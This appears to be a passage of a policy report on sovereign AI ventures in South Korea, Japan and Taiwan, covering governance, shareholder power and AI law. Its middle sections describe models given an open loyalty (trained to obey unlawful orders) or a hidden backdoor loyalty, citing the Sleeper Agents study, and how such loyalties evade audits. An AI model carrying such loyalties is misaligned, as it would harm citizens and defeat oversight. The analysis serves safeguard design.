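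Officials in Tokyo and Seoul have controlled companies while owning little or none of them since the 1950s, through MITI's informal guidance, Korean banks' pressure on LG and the pension fund's 10% stake in KT. This history suggests that soft nationalization is stronger when a company needs more money, and that it leaves few documents for a court or legislator to examine. A takeover requires a law, which a parliament debates, while a telephone call to a chief executive can stay secret for years, as the one to CJ did.

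### Would central control slow AI down?

The economic historian Frey (2025) also argues against concentration in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*. He says central direction works well for improving a known technology but badly for discovering a new one, because planners can't tell in advance which experiment will succeed. The Soviet Union put the first man in space but missed the computer revolution. In Japan, about two thirds of research went into better processes, which suited the country's closely linked business groups, and by 1980 Japanese car workers were 17% more productive than American ones. Japan fell behind when the most important innovations moved to software. In the United States, antitrust cases against IBM and AT&T opened the market to newcomers.

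If Frey is right, Noetra's 44 shareholders and the ministry's annual targets will probably produce a reliable industrial model that follows ideas from elsewhere. TSMC is a difficult case for his argument, because a government founded it and it created a new kind of business. But Frey could also cite TSMC as support, because the idea was Morris Chang's and the state later sold most of its shares.

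Part of Frey's case looks dated. In 2025 he cited low scores on a reasoning benchmark as evidence that making models bigger was not enough, but newer models have since scored far higher on it. He may still be right that competition produces more ideas than planning does.

Frey and Forethought disagree largely because they assume AI will improve at different speeds. If it improves slowly and many companies stay close to the front, competition limits each of them and a state-backed champion mostly wastes money. If one project pulls far ahead within months, its rivals can't restrain it, so its internal rules matter a great deal. Nobody knows which is more likely, so a Korean or Japanese venture should be designed to be tolerable in both cases.

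### An imaginary venture

Suppose the Korean government sets up a company to build a frontier model. The state has 31% of the votes, as it might in the planned frontier project. Five large companies have 12% each, and smaller investors share the other 9%. A shareholder agreement lets the science ministry veto directors, as the Japanese state can at Rapidus. The lead company, one of the five, supplies the chief executive and runs the data centre. The state pays for 10,000 processors and renews the funding every year. Ministries, the police, the army and the public all use the model.

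The state and any two of the large companies together have 55% of the votes, enough to choose the board. By default, that board would also approve the rules that the model follows, so the state and two companies could rewrite them.

In Korea, removing a director before the end of a term takes two thirds of the votes cast. If the government wanted to protect a chief executive, all the other shareholders together could still remove him, with 69% of the votes. But if one of the five large companies abstained, the motion would get 57 of every 88 votes cast, or 64.8%, and fail. The board could take away his title as chief executive by a simple majority, but only if enough directors were willing to defy the ministry.

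Small shareholders also have some power. Under Korean company law, an owner of 3% of the shares can ask a court to dismiss a director for serious misconduct if a shareholders' meeting has refused to, and an owner of 1% can ask a court to stop a director's illegal act if it threatens the company with irreparable harm. All five companies easily qualify. But each depends on the government for licences, contracts or chips, so it may prefer to keep quiet, as the donors to Park Geun-hye's foundations did.

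### Open loyalty

If the president's office wanted the police and army versions of the model to follow its orders without checking whether they are lawful, the change would be technically easy. A few engineers could train the model on examples of such obedience or write the rule into its standing instructions.

The engineers, the chief executive and many of the officials who used the system would know, and any of them could tell a legislator or a newspaper. The board could refuse the request, since the state alone can't outvote the companies, and the Constitutional Court could later find it unlawful.

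The danger grows if the state has its own copy of the weights, as Japan's NEDO plans to have for Noetra's model. The ministry could then hire another contractor to retrain the copy, using perhaps ten people with security clearances, and the company's board would have no say.

If the original model refuses unlawful orders, somebody has to deliberately remove that refusal to make it obey them. The refusal doesn't prevent abuse, but removing it creates witnesses and records, which prosecutors needed in the Korean scandals.

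### Hidden loyalty

The people who train the model would be best placed to give it a hidden loyalty, and most of them would work for the lead company or be on loan from the other shareholders. Suppliers of training data could also try, as could an intelligence agency with someone inside.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when a prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. This is far from a model that secretly works for a company chairman over many months, but it shows that a model can pass ordinary tests and still respond to a secret signal.

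Shareholders would probably not notice a hidden loyalty, because their right to inspect the company's books covers financial records but not training data. Comparing published weights, as outsiders did with Naver's model, can show where a component came from but not how it will respond to a particular phrase. The best evidence would be complete records of the training data and of who changed what. Upstage has shown that a Korean developer can open such records to outside experts, but it did so after an accusation, and a loyalty that nobody suspects would not lead to one.

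Courts can do little about a hidden loyalty in an AI system until someone finds proof of it. Only engineers who notice something odd and auditors with full access can stop it early. An espionage law like Taiwan's could make those engineers afraid to speak up.

### Exclusive access

The lead company runs the data centre. Without altering the model, it could give itself or the president's office the newest version months before anyone else, or far more computing power.

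Other users might notice their jobs waiting longer, and the technicians who allocate the processors would know why. A published record of who used how much computing power would help the other shareholders and the Assembly to check, but security agencies would probably ask to keep their use out of it.

Some abuses need so little computing power that exclusive access is unnecessary. The Korean censors of 1979 and 1980 reviewed about 2,400 articles a day. One modern AI processor running a fairly ordinary model could read that many in an hour or two. Limits on computing power would matter more for hacking other countries' networks or running thousands of simulated officials at once.

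### Changing the design

| Change to the venture | Open loyalty | Hidden loyalty | Exclusive access |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second supplier | Helps, because one company can refuse or expose the request | Helps unless both suppliers build on the same model or data | Helps most if each has its own data centre |
| Published weights | Little help, because the government can retrain its own copy | Helps testers, but also spreads the loyalty to every user | Helps, unless the newest version stays private |
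| A president with emergency powers | Much worse if soldiers can take over the data centre | Little direct effect | Much worse, because the president can cut off other users |

A second supplier is probably the most useful of these safeguards, and Korea may be about to give it up. Three teams were left in its model contest after August 2026 and three groups run its public chatbots, but its frontier project may have only one developer. Even with two suppliers, a flaw or loyalty could affect both if they started from the same Chinese open-weight model.

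Publishing the weights would also let North Korean hackers download the model as easily as South Korean journalists could, a risk that Bullock and colleagues would recognise. For a model that is good at finding software weaknesses, letting several independent South Korean institutions test and use it might be a better compromise than publishing it.

Emergency powers could overturn all these arrangements for a few hours. In 2024, about two and a half hours passed between Yoon's declaration of martial law and the Assembly's vote against it. In that time, a president who controlled the data centre could have an AI identify every message telling legislators where to meet, if the telecoms companies supplied the data. The AI could not have stopped members from climbing the Assembly's fence to get in and vote. The venture would be harder to misuse if no single site held every copy of the model,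 and if changes to the rules for the army and police took effect only after some weeks unless the Assembly agreed sooner.

The same test gives different results in Japan and Taiwan. Japan's constitution has no general emergency clause that lets a cabinet rule by decree, so a prime minister who wanted control of the model would more likely use contracts and guidance. In Taiwan, an emergency decree could stand for ten days before the legislature had to confirm it, and a government with an AI loyal to it could do a lot in that time.

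### What the three AI laws require

South Korea has the strictest of the three laws. Its AI Basic Act passed in December 2024. The effective date is January 22, 2026, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The act covers companies that develop AI and companies that offer products using it, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. That definition applies whether or not the state owns the company. The act also regulates "high-impact" uses, which include assessing school pupils and other areas that a presidential decree may add, according to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*.

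The duty that matters most for AGI is in Article 32. Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* says that companies must identify, assess and reduce risks if a system's training used more computing power than a threshold set by decree. The government set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A contest team with 1,000 B200 chips would need nearly seventeen months to reach it at the chips' full theoretical speed in 16-bit arithmetic, and real training is much slower. The frontier project's 10,000 newer chips could pass it within a few months. So the rule would probably apply to the model that Korea now plans but not to those it has supported so far.

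The penalties are small, with fines of up to 30 million won (around $20,000). The government promised "minimum necessary regulation" and a guidance period before imposing any fines, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. Article 4 excludes AI that is used only for national defence or security and is specified by decree. A general model used by both the army and the public would still fall under the Act, but a copy retrained for the army alone could fall outside it. An open loyalty would also be easiest to add to that copy.

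The Act promotes AI as well as regulating it. State bodies must give AI products priority consideration when they buy, and officials are not liable for losses from such purchases unless they acted deliberately or with gross negligence, Asia Business Daily reports. In July 2026 the government approved a revised decree defining which products get this priority, according to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026). An official who buys a model without looking closely at how the company trained it therefore faces little risk of liability.

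Japan's AI Promotion Act, which the Diet passed in May 2025, contains no new rules or penalties. *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a paper for the American think tank CSIS, calls it a "basic law". The Act creates a strategy headquarters in the government and provides for guidelines, studies of cases where AI has infringed people's rights, and guidance to companies. In 2024 the ruling party considered notification and reporting duties for developers of advanced AI, but the Act does not include them, and it has almost no requirements from which defence work could be exempted.

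CSIS explains that this approach may work in Japan because most companies follow government norms anyway, as part of the relationship between officials and industry. This compliance is more reassuring to people worried about careless companies than to people worried about the relationship itself. A company may legally decline guidance under the Act, but a venture that needs METI funding every year may not feel free to.

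Taiwan's legislature passed an AI Basic Act in December 2025. It sets out principles, such as human autonomy, transparency and accountability, and gives ministries the job of writing detailed rules. The act has no penalties for developers, so any binding requirements on Taiwanese AI companies will come from the ministries' rules or from older laws on privacy, secrets and exports.

| | South Korea | Japan | Taiwan |
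|---|---|---|---|
| New duties for developers | Safety measures above a computing threshold, labels on AI content, rules for high-impact uses | None that are binding | None directly |
| Penalties | Fines of up to 30 million won | None | None |
| Defence and security | Exempts AI used only for these purposes | Nothing to exempt | Nothing to exempt |
| Main public body | Science ministry | Cabinet headquarters that relies on other ministries' experts | National Science and Technology Council |

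In all three countries, the officials who oversee AI are close to those who pay for it. The Korean science ministry is responsible for the Act (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026). It also runs the model contest and plans to take shares in the frontier developer. Taiwan's science council manages the parks where TSMC leases its land. According to CSIS, only METI and the communications ministry have much AI expertise in Japan, and the Cabinet Office borrows most of its specialists from them. METI also funds Noetra. The IPA, which holds the state's Rapidus shares, represents Japan's AI safety institute in work with American counterparts. METI had a similar double role in nuclear power before the Fukushima accident.

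Other countries have the same weakness. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers AI rules in places that host no frontier developer. Only 22% of the provisions studied were in binding law, and outside the European Union no jurisdiction legally required a model developer to have its model evaluated. Almost none of the bodies that evaluated models had the power to act on the results. An auditor who found a hidden loyalty in our imaginary venture might only be able to publish a report.

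### The objection that they won't build AGI first

One objection to these arguments is that AGI will come from the United States or China, because all three countries are well behind the leading developers. Schwab and colleagues call jurisdictions in this position "AI middle powers", which must govern models built elsewhere by companies they can neither license nor tax. They quote the policy analyst Anton Leicht, who thinks that the desire for sovereign AI will leave such countries on a "permanent periphery" and that they should focus on how people use AI.

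The objection is strongest in Forethought's scenario. If the first AGI project soon dominates the world, it hardly matters who holds 31% of a company in Seoul. It would matter more whether Korea, Japan and Taiwan belonged to the coalition that controlled the project, and on what terms.

In slower scenarios the objection is much weaker. A government doesn't need the world's best AI to replace its clerks, and the censorship in the example requires only a model that already exists. Countries a year behind will still reach AGI a year later, or download someone else's, and their citizens will then face the same questions about who commands it.

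Relying on American models also changes who can stop an abuse. The American order that withdrew two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 was a good argument for a national model. But a Korean president who wanted to use an American model against his own citizens would have to get past the developer's rules, and perhaps the US government. Neither would be a dependable safeguard, since the company might cooperate and Washington might prefer a friendly strongman. Still, they are among the few parties that a Korean president can't dismiss, prosecute or defund. A national model would remove this outside check, so domestic checks would have to be stronger.

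The companies that build sovereign AI may not be independent of foreign developers. SoftBank is one of Noetra's founders. According to CSIS, it also announced the Stargate data centre project with OpenAI in January 2025, with President Trump present, and a partnership with OpenAI for Japan two weeks later. If Noetra's interests clashed with OpenAI's, it isn't obvious which side SoftBank would take.

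The United States also depends on the three countries. Forethought suggests that other countries could check a leading AGI project, and gain access to its model, by threatening to restrict essential components for making chips. Few countries could make that threat more credibly than these three. But the United States protects all of them militarily, and restricting supplies would not stop the processors it already has. Such a threat is also weaker once others prepare for it, as Korea did after Japan's export controls of 2019 and as the United States is doing with TSMC's factories in Arizona.
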